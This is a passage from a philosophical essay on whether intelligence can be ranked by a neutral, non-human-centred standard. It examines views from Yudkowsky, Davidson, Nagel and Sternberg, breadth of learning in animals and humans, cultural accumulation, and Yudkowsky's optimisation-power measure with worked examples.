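Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classify intelligence, like health and well-being, as a "thick" concept, which both describes and evaluates something. On this view, when we call behaviour intelligent we are partly approving of it, so nobody can decide what counts as intelligent without deciding what is desirable. They think that people with different values can legitimately disagree about the definition, and they object only when researchers treat the choice as purely technical. For instance, they criticise one well-known definition of artificial general intelligence for leaving out physical tasks without explanation, although such tasks seem no harder to test than others.

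But we can call someone intelligent without approving of anything he does. A detective may think a murderer highly intelligent and wish he were stupid. Someone who thinks intelligence is a thick concept could reply that the detective still admires how well the murderer planned. But "well" means well judged by the murderer's own aims, and whether his plan achieved them is a question of fact.

The comparison with health also helps the critic less than it might seem. A vet who says that a horse is ill relies on a view about what is good for horses, and hardly at all on her own tastes. So a concept can involve values without being centred on humans. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a stronger argument about the choice of tasks. Somebody has to decide whether making coffee in a strange kitchen is a test of intelligence, because facts about the task don't settle the question.

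### Surprise

Desmond and Haslam go further and argue that intelligence exists only relative to an observer's expectations. They compare it to a rainbow, which is real, but only for someone with the sun behind them and drops of water in front. In their view, we see intelligence when somebody gets a result that our picture of the world had not led us to expect. People were impressed when an octopus named Otto shorted out his aquarium's electrics by shooting jets of water at the bright lights near his tank. A ground squirrel that freezes in front of a car impresses nobody, although freezing is an equally well-tried way of avoiding predators. Once we understand how an animal or a machine does something, it no longer surprises us and we stop calling it intelligent, as many people did with chess.

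This is plausible as psychology, but an outcome can surprise us without our crediting anyone with intelligence, as when someone wins the lottery. We also often attribute skill because we expect success. When a grandmaster wins yet again, no one is surprised, and we don't think less of her mind. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a foreign city. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would win without knowing what moves it would make.

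Another of Desmond and Haslam's examples counts against their view. *Portia* spiders can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. This discovery surprised people, but Desmond and Haslam agree that it did not change what the spiders had been doing. The observers had been wrong about the spiders. Desmond and Haslam could answer that route-planning is real and "intelligence" is only our label for a jumble of such abilities. That position is respectable, but it depends on denying that the abilities form a cluster, and the theory of surprise does little to support that denial.

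### Pointing at civilisation

Yudkowsky prefers to point at intelligence before trying to define it. He imagines early scientists who wonder why fire is hot and are asked what they mean by "fire". He thinks it would be presumptuous to answer "the release of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. They should point to the bright, hot stuff coming out of a heap of sticks. By "intelligence" he likewise means the stuff coming out of brains that can play chess, sell bonds, invent guns and work out gravity by watching lights in the sky. He also defines intelligence in terms of steering the future towards preferred outcomes, but he counts that definition as part of his theory.

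Desmond and Haslam also mention phlogiston as a reminder that having a word for something does not guarantee that it exists. Both points are fair. But fire was real even though phlogiston was not, so people who had only pointed to fire, without explaining it, could still study it after the phlogiston theory collapsed.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same method in *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page from the website for their book. By "human-level intelligence" they mean whatever quality enables humans, unlike chimpanzees, to build and maintain a technological civilisation. They imagine meeting aliens about as technologically advanced as we are, who might be better at poker and worse at abstract mathematics, or think more slowly and remember more. They ask who could say whether these aliens are "human-level", and why we shouldn't ask instead whether humans are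 "alien level". They are happy to give up the label as long as some word remains for being past the threshold that separates humans from chimpanzees. They argue that this threshold is hard to miss, since chimpanzees do not write at all, not even bad scientific papers.

On this account, humans are one example of general intelligence and need not be the standard for it. Chemists could start with water from a particular lake and arrive at H₂O, a formula that applies to water anywhere. Similarly, if aliens used their own civilisation as an example of intelligence and we used ours, we might both turn out to be referring to the same quality.

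The term "general intelligence" might also refer to several things at once. Building a radio telescope or a civilisation takes hands, speech, long childhoods, large populations and thousands of years of accumulated know-how, as well as clever brains. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that humans had general intelligence long before they smelted iron or wrote, and needed time to use it. This is likely, since children from societies without writing can learn to read. But then the important thing is the ability to learn, and civilisation is one of its possible results. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is obvious, but only one species is on our side of it, so we can't use a second case to work out which of the many differences between them matter most.

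### Two ideals of neutrality

The philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of an "absolute conception" of the world is central to his 1978 book on Descartes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*. In a later lecture, which Hilary Putnam quotes in *Reply to Bernard Williams' "Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline"*, Williams explained it as a representation of the world that is as independent as possible of the local perspectives and idiosyncrasies of enquirers. It includes mass and electric charge but not green, because creatures with different eyes might have no use for the concept of green.

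Intelligence is unlikely to belong to the vocabulary of physics, as mass and charge do, but tigers and poisons don't belong to it either, and there are plenty of facts about both. If only that vocabulary counts as neutral, the critic has shown that intelligence is in the same position as most of biology. A more useful question to take from Williams is whether investigators very unlike us could arrive at the same concept. They might well arrive at the concept of a creature that can learn many different things, though they could hardly arrive at the concept of a good sonnet.

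In his review of Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), titled *A Passion for the Beyond*, Williams explains that objectivity for Nagel is a style of understanding. A person practises it by stepping back from their own point of view and trying to describe it from outside, as one among others with no special privileges. This can be done by degrees. Reason, in another review, *Creative Philosophizing*, describes Nagel as trying to get away first from the personal viewpoint and then from the human or even the mammalian one.

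Nagel thought an objective account would always leave something out, such as how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach. This matters less for intelligence, because we can find out what a cockroach is able to learn without knowing what it is like to be one. And if neutrality comes in degrees, we can make progress without reaching a completely neutral view. For example, an experimenter who realises that her rats would do better with smells than with pictures has already moved away from a purely human point of view.

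### Recognising a mind unlike our own

There may be a limit to how far we can step back from our own concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) rejected the idea that people, or other creatures, might have systems of concepts so different that nothing in one could be translated into the other. He argued that speaking a language requires many precise beliefs and intentions, and that we can hardly attribute such beliefs to a speaker unless we can translate the speaker's words into our own. So if we couldn't interpret any of the noises a creature made, we would have no good reason to think it was speaking.

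Bringing in an interpreter does not help. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, which the Saturnians can translate. But how do we know that the Saturnian is translating? The Saturnian may tell us so, or seem to, but then we have to wonder whether we have understood Saturnian. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* explains that we could therefore never be entitled to conclude that somebody else's ideas were utterly unlike ours.

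If Davidson is right, humans can recognise a mind only by making sense of it in human terms, and we will not recognise any mind we fail to make sense of. This appears to support the critic's claim that we find intelligence only in what resembles us, but it counts equally against the critic's claim that another species might have a wholly different standard. To know that elephants rank minds in their own way, we would have to interpret them as ranking minds, and by then we would share a good deal with them. Davidson argues that different points of view make sense only if there is a common system of coordinates on which to plot them.

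The argument is also about language and the complicated attitudes that go with it. To discover that a *Portia* spider plans its route, researchers only had to assume that it was trying to reach its prey, and they did not have to translate a language.

*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out Nagel's reply that reality might contain things we could never conceive. Nagel asks us to imagine people whose mental age never rises above nine. They will never understand some truths that we do, for instance in mathematics. Similarly, beings might exist who could understand things that we never could. The people Nagel imagines would be wrong to conclude that nothing lies beyond their understanding, and we would make the same mistake by concluding this about ourselves.

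Edward thinks this makes Nagel's view attractive but doesn't answer Davidson, because Nagel never discusses Davidson's reasons, which draw on Alfred Tarski's work on truth. He also thinks the two views may not conflict. Suppose a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign because the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain the checkmate using only words and ideas the child already has, but the child still cannot follow. Similarly, a superior being's statements might be translatable into our language even if we could not understand them.

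That is probably the best way to reconcile the two philosophers, and it lets us recognise minds greater than our own by their results, as we recognise that a dog's nose is better than ours. Davidson's argument is stronger against the idea of a mind that shares nothing with us, not even a goal we could see it reach. We might pass such a mind every day without noticing it, and no standard could help us rank it, but the same would be true of any other species that could not recognise it.

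### Whose viewpoint?

People also differ among themselves about what intelligence is. The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2002), in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, reports that rural Kenyans use four words for it: *rieko* (knowledge and skills), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (understanding how to handle real-life problems) and *paro* (initiative). Only *rieko* refers directly to the kind of ability schools teach. Taiwanese conceptions included getting on with other people and knowing when to show one's intellect and when not to. A study of 359 parents from several ethnic groups in San Jose, California, found that children did better at school the more closely their parents' idea of intelligence matched their teachers'.

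Tests can favour one group of people much as they can favour one species. *Academic and practical intelligence* (Grigorenko, Meier and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier comparison of memory in Western adults and Moroccan rug dealers. The Westerners did better on a fairly abstract test, and the rug dealers were better at remembering the patterns on rugs.

*The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a study of 85 children in a village in western Kenya, 43 boys and 42 girls aged 12 to 15. Sternberg and his colleagues tested the children's knowledge of herbal medicines. Most of the children had parasitic infections at any given time, and they used the remedies on themselves or others about once a week. The test covered how to identify each medicine, where it came from, what it was for and how much to take. The children also took a standard test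 of abstract reasoning with patterns, and vocabulary tests in English and in Dholuo, the language they spoke at home.

Scores on the medicine test did not correlate with scores on the reasoning test. Their correlation with vocabulary scores was negative and statistically significant, meaning that children who knew more about medicines tended to know fewer words. The correlations were still trivial or negative after the researchers allowed for the families' social and economic status. The researchers had not expected the negative result. Their explanation, based on observations by two anthropologists on the team, is that most families saw little use in Western schooling for children who would grow up to farm. In their account, children who spent their time learning about remedies put less effort into school, and good pupils learned less about remedies.

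The study shows that school-type tests can miss knowledge that matters a great deal where people live. It is weaker evidence about intelligence as an ability to learn, because a test of remedies measures what children have learned, which depends on what their families chose to teach. The sample was also small and from a single village. Grigorenko and colleagues note that practical and academic scores have sometimes correlated positively in other studies.

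Sternberg answers the first complaint by denying that there is a sharp line between ability and learned expertise. He points out that scores on tests of abstract reasoning, which are meant to depend little on knowledge, have risen even faster over the generations than vocabulary scores. In a study in Tanzania that supports him, his team gave 358 schoolchildren reasoning tests, taught them relevant skills for five to ten minutes, and tested them again. The first and second scores correlated at only about 0.3, compared with 0.8 in a control group of 100 children who had no teaching. The second scores were also better at predicting how the children did on other mental tests. So the first test had partly measured how used the children were to being tested.

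Grigorenko and colleagues ran a similar study of 261 Yup'ik adolescents in Alaska. Everyday knowledge of Yup'ik life helped predict which of them were known for the qualities their communities valued, and did so better in the villages than in a more urban community. The researchers decline to say whether there "really" is a general factor in human intelligence, because they think the question easily becomes one of definition. A general factor usually appears under a narrow definition of intelligence and weakens or disappears under a broad one.

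Sternberg still holds that the components of intelligence are the same in every culture and that people apply them to different things. When his team asked workers in the United States and Spain how they would handle situations in an entry-level job, the preferred answers in the two countries correlated at 0.91. In the Kenyan village, a child from a family that valued school would probably have learned more English words and fewer remedies. Neither the vocabulary score nor the remedies score measured how easily that child could have learned the other subject.

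## Breadth of learning as a neutral standard

The most obvious standard that might refute premise 4 is breadth of learning. On this view, humans stand out because they learn so many domains for which they have no inborn equipment, and the value of those domains doesn't matter.

### Bees, beavers, falcons and whales

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that bees build hives but not dams, and that beavers build dams but can't learn to build hives, whereas a human can learn to do both by watching them. In another version of the example, Yudkowsky describes a human who looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam strengthened by a honeycomb structure inside. An animal born with both instincts would build hives and dams but have no reason to put one inside the other.

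Humans also find some things easier to learn than others. Yudkowsky's example is that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although he considers calculus objectively much easier. But generality comes in degrees, so the reply only requires that humans can learn a far broader range of things than other animals can.

Hives and dams look like engineering, so a critic could still object that these examples appeal to a species of engineers. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that avoids this objection on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Neither animal would survive the other's dive. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed.

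This comparison no longer uses a human list. Falcons and whales live by diving, so either might well put diving at the top of its own list of achievements. According to premise 3, another species' list would give a different ranking, but humans would come first on both of these lists.

The example is incomplete because it compares only top speed and greatest depth, the parts of a hunt that an engine or a steel hull can easily beat. A falcon dives to catch a bird in mid-air, which nobody does in a jet. Humans also picked the two animals. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel list things that humans cannot do, such as detecting electrical fields in water or dodging softballs while hovering in place.

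Chilson and Schwitzgebel also name the deep sea and the middle of the sky among the places where almost all our plans would quickly fail. They are imagining a person who suddenly finds himself there, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who seem to contradict them, are describing a species that has had time to prepare. A standard based on learning ought to allow time to learn, but anyone applying it must then decide whether the submarine counts as part of what the person has learned.

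### What different tasks have in common

It is puzzling that humans can build rockets when no human ancestor ever did. Yudkowsky's explanation is that tasks which look different require much of the same mental work. He imagines an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain and sees little in common between captaining a ship and working at an anvil, or between fighting with a spear and fighting with a sword and shield. Yet humans are better than other primates at all of these, and evolution did not prepare them for each one separately. Yudkowsky infers that the tasks share some subproblems, such as correcting a movement while making it, and that human brains are better at solving them. He calls the example hugely oversimplified, since human and chimpanzee brains differ in many ways.

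Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a similar difference with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs to visit, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but she will struggle to drive anywhere else without directions. Beth can go anywhere, and what she has learned also helps her avoid the rush hour or design streets for another town. Counting the trips each can make in the first week would miss most of this difference.

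A machine designed to drive blue cars could also drive red ones unless its designers added something to stop it. Yudkowsky uses this example to show how strange it can be to deny that tasks overlap. He invents a sceptic who says that the machine would have no reason to be any good with red cars.

Yudkowsky also describes the opposite mistake, thinking that even noughts and crosses requires everything a human mind can do. Some experts made a milder version of this mistake about Go, which turned out not to need general intelligence. This is a problem for his argument that people tend to underestimate how much tasks have in common, because the differences are visible and the shared mental work is not. He may be right about ships and anvils, but the experts on Go overestimated the overlap.

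Reversing a hash function is the extreme case of a problem where learning doesn't transfer, because it shares almost no useful subproblems with any other problem. Finding the string behind one hash doesn't help someone find the string behind the next. How broadly a mind can learn therefore depends on the structure of the problems as well as on the mind, and humans may still be narrow specialists relative to the range of all possible problems.

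Shared subproblems help the case for a neutral standard. If driving a blue car and driving a red one require the same mental work, they do so whether or not anyone cares about cars. But Yudkowsky's hypothesis is about the problems that humans can approach, and a critic will ask whether those seem so numerous and varied only because humans are judging them.

### Counting domains

Ranking minds by breadth requires counting the domains they can learn. A commenter on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* says that humans specialise in "hundreds or thousands" of domains, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution had produced no specialists. A more exact count seems hard to obtain.

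Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no exact figure for a system's general intelligence could be right. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and they argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh the goals and environments. If a Model X gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, there would always be an about equally plausible Model Y that gave a very different result.

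Even with only three abilities, the ranking of minds can depend on how their scores are combined. The forum post gives hypothetical minds scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three scores to get a mind's overall power. By this rule, a mind that scores 100, 5 and 5 beats one that scores 10 for everything, by 2,500 to 1,000. If we judged each mind by its weakest ability instead, the second mind would win by 10 to 5.

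How abilities are divided into domains can also reverse a ranking, even when the abilities and the rule for adding them up stay the same. Suppose an imaginary food-storing bird is better than a human without pen or paper at remembering where it hid its food, what each store contains, how long ago it hid the food and which stores it has already emptied. The human is better at language, arithmetic, map-making and written music. Whichever is better at a domain wins it.

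| Division | Domains the bird wins | Domains the human wins | Broader mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Food storage (1) | Language, arithmetic, map-making, written music (4) | Human |
| Second | Places, contents, dates, emptied stores (4) | Using symbols (1) | Bird |

The first division looks natural to us because we know human subjects in detail and lump the bird's abilities together. But biologists divide the bird's abilities in much the way the second division does. According to *Caching for where and what*, animals that store food in many places have to remember what each store contains as well as where it is, and black-capped chickadees can remember whether a seed has its shell on. *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice* describes "spatial memory" as a name for a diverse collection of memory systems. It distinguishes long-term memory for places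 that stay the same from the ability to update that memory as old stores run out and new ones appear.

Someone who wanted to credit the bird with broader learning could count a fifth domain by separating recollection of a hiding place from a sense, on arriving, that the place is familiar. *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* suggests that recollection should matter more to Clark's nutcrackers than to titmice. Nutcrackers can hide food up to 32 kilometres from their home range, so searching for a place that seems familiar could mean flying a long way.

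It is also fairly safe to assume that the bird would beat a human. Kelly (2017) says that squirrels can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. It once seemed implausible that any animal could find so many stores from memory, and *Adding the neuro to cognition* notes that this is still not easy to prove. But laboratory experiments soon made it fairly clear that food-storing birds rely more on memory for places than on methods of searching.

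Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, argue that minds and the world do not come already divided into domains, a division that could have settled the dispute between the friend of the bird and the friend of the human. In their account, a domain is a subject matter at which some mental mechanism is directed, and it counts as a single subject because "minds like ours" treat it as a natural category. Cows, shoelaces, exoplanets and musical instruments do not form a domain for us, but they would for a creature whose mind had a mechanism for dealing with exactly those four things as one kind. Margolis and Laurence see no harm in this, since they want to explain how minds work and don't need to count domains. But they also accept that a domain can be as small as shaking hands, and a count that gave handshaking the same weight as language would be useless for ranking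 minds.

The same difficulty affects the word "general". In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, Wheeler and Atkinson give the example of a crab's shell, which protects the crab from predators that use pincers and from others that crush their prey. The shell is fairly general if each form of attack counts as a separate domain, but specialised if "being attacked by predators" counts as one domain. Wheeler and Atkinson see no reason to prefer either description, and they suspect that many questions about whether a mental mechanism is general or specialised have the same problem.

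Some rankings are still more reasonable than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. If each domain's weight goes to the mind that is better at it, a program that excels only at chess outranks a human only if chess gets more than half the total weight. The bird would also do badly on a full list of abilities. The four human abilities in the example are a tiny sample of what people learn, and the bird would stay ahead only if nearly all the rest were grouped into a handful of domains. But a critic can fairly ask who decides which ways of dividing and weighting domains are plausible.

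### Three possible repairs

A defender of breadth might count two domains as separate only if the skills behind them are independent. Biologists can investigate this regardless of what the skills are for. For instance, researchers found that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region, specifically affected chickadees' ability to retrieve stored food. If the bird's four kinds of memory always failed together, that would be a good reason to count them as one kind.

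This repair would penalise the most general minds. If Yudkowsky is right, humans handle ships, anvils and rockets with many of the same underlying skills, so they have fewer independent skills than their list of achievements suggests. An insect with fifty separate instincts would outscore a mind that learned everything with a single all-purpose mechanism. To avoid this, we would have to ask whether the problems are independent, rather than the skills. But by Arbital's criterion that depends on the kind of learner, so humans would have to choose a learner instead of a list of domains.

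Another way to make the standard neutral is to count only what a species can learn that its ancestors never had to deal with. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* argues that a mechanism fitted to problems that recurred in the past cannot, by definition, solve a new one, so an animal that solves new problems must have a more general mechanism. This gives each species a test based on its own history. Humans get credit for the Moon landing because, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe, none of their ancestors faced anything like a vacuum. A dog that learns to open a door by pawing at the handle also gets some credit, but a bird gets none for storing food if its memory evolved for that purpose.

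Judging intelligence by breadth of learning is an improvement, but it can also count against humans. If Noam Chomsky is right that people have an inborn faculty for acquiring language, learning to speak counts for little or nothing by this standard, although it is one of the achievements people are proudest of.

But whether a problem is new depends on how we describe it. Steering a rocket to the Moon is new under that description, but it is also a case of aiming a missile at a moving target, which is a very old problem. Wheeler and Atkinson include throwing things at prey or enemies among the problems that human minds evolved to solve. People also grow up surrounded by new things that other people have made, while a whale in the open sea meets few of them, so a count of the new skills each species has actually learned would favour humans even if whales could learn just as much.

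We can also compare breadth without counting domains, by calling one mind broader than another only if it can learn everything the other can and something else as well. No division into domains could then put the narrower mind ahead, because the broader mind could learn every domain that the narrower one could. Human choices still affect what we accept as success at a task, but nobody has to decide how many domains there are or how much each one matters.

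A drawback of this test is that it leaves many pairs of minds unranked. An unaided human probably can't match a jay's memory for hidden food, and a jay can't learn arithmetic to a human level, so neither counts as broader than the other. This is no reason to reject the test, since a neutral standard may leave some comparisons open. With a notebook, though, a human could record thousands of hiding places, along with their contents and dates, and might then equal the jay at everything that matters for finding food. In the falcon and whale example, the human likewise has enough equipment to cover the other animals' abilities.

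### Brains and accumulated culture

Another objection is that breadth of learning may belong to human culture and not to individual human minds. No one person could have worked out how to build a submarine, because it takes metallurgy, mathematics and many other skills that people developed over generations.

History gives this objection some force. People 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but they had no rockets, farms or writing. In a forum discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one contributor dates the origin of *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago, the start of farming to about 12,000 and modern-style writing to perhaps 5,000. He asks whether we can be sure that people from the first nine-tenths of that period would look much more intelligent to us than chimpanzees. The number of domains humans have mastered has risen enormously in the last few thousand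 years, and better brains are unlikely to be the reason.

Another contributor to the discussion summarises *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which gives many examples of European explorers who died because they lacked the knowledge that local people relied on. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions an example that Henrich has used elsewhere. Robert Burke's expedition of 1860 failed to cross the Australian desert safely, despite having advanced technology and spending a long time there. Burke's men had the same kind of brain as the Aboriginal people who had lived in such country for thousands of years, but lacked their knowledge of how to survive there.

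Some of these instructions are almost impossible for one person to work out. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. Small amounts cause harm over many years but can't be tasted, so a clever cook who shortened the process would notice nothing wrong. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* cites this as a practice that people have to keep up even though their own intelligence might lead them to change it. It argues that a population of fairly unintelligent people, inventing and selecting ideas over many generations, can produce something that no single genius could.

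Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, studied a similar difficulty. In their experiment, people went on simulated hunts and tried to improve a virtual arrowhead, either by trial and error or by copying others. Trial and error works well when each small improvement to the design brings a slightly better result. It works much less well when people can't tell from a design's results that it is close to the best one, and there copying solved the problem.

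All this explains how humans came to know so much, but not why they can learn from each other. Bees have lived beside farmers for thousands of years and have learned nothing about farming, while a human baby born in the same village can learn most of what the villagers know. So at least part of the explanation for the human capacity for culture must lie in individual brains.

One contributor to the forum discussion disagrees, saying that individual humans and chimpanzees are virtually equal in intelligence, and that chimpanzees merely fail to imitate reliably enough for knowledge to build up. As evidence, he claims that a child who grows up without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. This is poor evidence, because such children have usually also suffered terrible neglect. A defender of breadth could accept his point about imitation, because reliable imitation would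 be an ability that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and it gives humans access to an immense number of domains.

The ability also seems to be older than its most impressive results. As another contributor replies, early members of our species already had to cook and grind their food using methods they learned from others. They were probably much better than other animals at passing on knowledge long before farming began.

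*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* offers some support for the view that culture requires a certain level of individual ability. It finds that when learners take in too little information, their behaviour is too unreliable for others to benefit from copying it, so social learning never becomes established. It also cites earlier observations that culture starts to accumulate only once individual problem-solving passes certain thresholds. But the most capable learners had little need to learn from others, so heavy reliance on culture does not by itself indicate a better brain. Biologists have yet to test the paper's predictions on real species.

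Brains and social life may have shaped each other. *The origins of human cumulative culture* traces accurate copying and teaching to the way hunter-gatherers live, moving often and keeping ties with relatives and others across a wide network of camps. On this account, that way of life favoured individuals who were good at passing on knowledge, and it spread the knowledge among so many people that the group could solve problems its members could not solve alone.

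Breadth can therefore change when no individual mind has changed. According to the summary of Henrich's book, some isolated populations became too small to maintain complex technologies and lost the ability to make boats, but their children were not born with narrower minds than their great-grandparents. A standard of breadth for individual minds has to compare what they can learn from the same teaching, as experiments with apes and children try to do. A standard for whole groups can include boats and submarines, but it is then hardly fair to compare thousands of human engineers with one whale.

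## Success at one's own goals and power over the world as standards

We can judge how well an agent gets what it wants without deciding whether its goals are worthwhile. By this standard, we don't have to choose between a human's list of achievements and an elephant's. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopt a standard of this kind in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They say it avoids the common objections to human-centred notions of intelligence, for which they cite Greenfield.

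The standard comes from Yudkowsky, who defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He starts with optimisation, which means steering the world towards outcomes the agent prefers. He then divides by the resources the agent used, since even a blind search will find a good solution if it runs long enough. Finally, he requires the agent to succeed in many domains, which rules out a program that only plays chess.

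### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky explains how to measure optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from 2008. We list the possible outcomes, count those that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got, and divide by the total. The agent's optimisation power is minus the base-two logarithm of that share:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

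Optimisation can be measured in bits. An agent scores one bit for achieving an outcome in the half it likes best, and each further bit halves that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good as the one it achieved, so it scores two bits.

Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes, all with equal weight, and an agent likes four of them equally and prefers them to all the rest. If it reaches one of the four, the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and its score is 8 bits. The table shows how the score changes if the agent reaches the same outcome but its preferences or our description of the possibilities are different.

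| Change | Share at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/1,024 | 8 bits |
| The agent likes 508 other outcomes just as much | 512/1,024 | 1 bit |
| The agent's preferences are the exact opposite | 1,024/1,024 | 0 bits |
| The best four outcomes have a quarter of the total weight | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Each of the other 1,020 outcomes becomes four separate outcomes | 4/4,084 | about 10 bits |

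The score should change when the preferences do, because an agent that would have been happy with half of the possible outcomes didn't have to aim carefully. The last two rows are more worrying, because the agent wants and does the same thing in both, and the score changes only because we calculate it differently.

The weights usually represent how likely each outcome would be without the agent's efforts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls this the default distribution, and allows it to mean what we expect either if we don't act or if we take some default action. A driver who does nothing at the wheel will probably crash, but one who brakes by default will probably be safe. The same safe arrival could therefore count as many bits of optimisation or hardly any, depending on which default we use.

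The number of outcomes is also a matter of choice. In the usual example, a solution so good that it would take a million random tries to match scores 19.9 bits, but *How to measure optimisation power* asks what would count as a random try. Shuffling the letters of a book would almost never produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, and neither would shuffling its words, but the odds would differ, and so would Shakespeare's score.

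The formula also gives odd results when outcomes vary continuously. *Draft introduction to optimization* considers outcomes that can be any number from 0 to 1, giving intervals of equal length equal weight. If lower numbers are better, a result of 0.001 scores about 10 bits, and a result of exactly 0 scores infinitely many. Every halving of the distance to 0 adds a bit, even if the agent barely cares about the difference, because the formula uses only the order of the agent's preferences, not their strength.

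None of these choices has to favour humans. If a human and an alien agreed on the outcomes, the weights and the agent's preferences, they would calculate the same score. But the formula does not provide any of these, so they would have to agree on all three before they could compare agents.

### What the score leaves out

Optimisation power does not measure how hard a problem seems to us. A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog imagined writing out 10 million binary digits so that no two neighbours differed. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so finding one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. Far more strings would make a pleasant song if a computer played them as a music file, so writing the song takes fewer bits, although almost anyone would find it harder.

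Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only because we spot the pattern at once. A mind that missed the pattern and had to try strings at random would find it much harder than the song. Similarly, *Measuring Optimization Power* says that people who judge solutions by how impressive they are give little credit for one they consider obvious, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. They also give a computer program credit only once, for the work of writing it, although the program has to find a new solution every time it runs. Yudkowsky concludes that measuring impressiveness requires bringing in a good deal about humans, so he leaves it out of the formula.

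This counts in favour of Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim, because a critic can't accuse the formula of rewarding what humans admire. But it also means that a high score may have little to do with intelligence.

### A bee, a thermostat and a stone

Honeybees build a double-sided sheet of hexagonal cells, which saves wax and space. Very few arrangements of wax would do this. If 1,000 pieces of wax could each go in either of two places, and only one arrangement made a proper comb, the finished comb would score 1,000 bits. A person who chose the best of a million job offers would score about 20 bits on the same measure.

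A thermostat can do even better. Suppose an unheated house could be at any temperature from 0 to 32 degrees, and the thermostat keeps it within a one-degree band, which scores 5 bits. If we count every hour separately and treat the hours as independent, the thermostat scores 43,800 bits in a year. Its designer might still say that it has solved one fairly simple problem.

We might object that thermostats don't want anything. Yudkowsky's own test is whether talking about a goal helps us describe what happens. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing to the description. Similarly, we can describe a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on below a certain temperature. Goals are more useful for describing bees, which repair a comb after kinds of damage we could not have listed in advance.

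But by this test, whether something has goals depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could predict our brains like the moving parts of a machine. This dependence on the observer threatens the standard's neutrality, so it is a more serious problem than the choice of weights. We could reply that humans have goals whether or not anybody needs to mention them, but then we need some other way to find out which things have goals and what those goals are.

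The formula also shouldn't give credit to an agent whose goal is whatever would happen anyway. Suppose someone says that a stone wants to lie on the exact square metre where it is lying. If every square metre of the Earth's surface has equal weight, the stone scores about 49 bits for staying put. With the default distribution it scores about 0 bits, because it was almost certain to stay there. Yudkowsky's test also rules out the stone, because assuming it has this wish tells us nothing we didn't already know from its position.

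People are harder to score, because an agent's success depends on its goals and circumstances as well as its ability. A hermit who is equally content with every outcome scores 0 bits, even if she was once a brilliant mathematician. Someone equally brilliant who wants only to live for ever will also score badly, because nothing he can do brings him close to that goal. Similarly, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that intelligence doesn't help at fair roulette, helps a little at blackjack and helps a great deal at chess. To isolate an agent's ability, we would have to ask how well it could pursue other goals, and somebody would have to choose those goals.

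### Choices in "cross-domain" and "efficient"

Requiring success in many domains keeps the bee and the thermostat from scoring highly, but it also brings back the problem of counting domains. We could avoid counting them by adding up an agent's bits across all domains, but the number of bits available in each domain depends on how we choose to weight its outcomes. If a chess game has three equally weighted outcomes, a win is worth 1.6 bits. If the weights come from how often random moves would beat a grandmaster, the same win is worth far more. We could therefore make chess dominate the total by choosing the weights.

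Dividing by resources creates similar problems. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human has over 80 billion, so if they earned equal scores and we divided by neurons, the bee would be about 80,000 times as efficient. We could also divide by energy, time or money. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of the post in which Yudkowsky proposed the definition, mentions dividing by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the agent. This would lower the bee's score, since natural selection largely designed the comb. But it would lower a human engineer's score too, since natural selection also produced the human brain and the engineer has had years of teaching.

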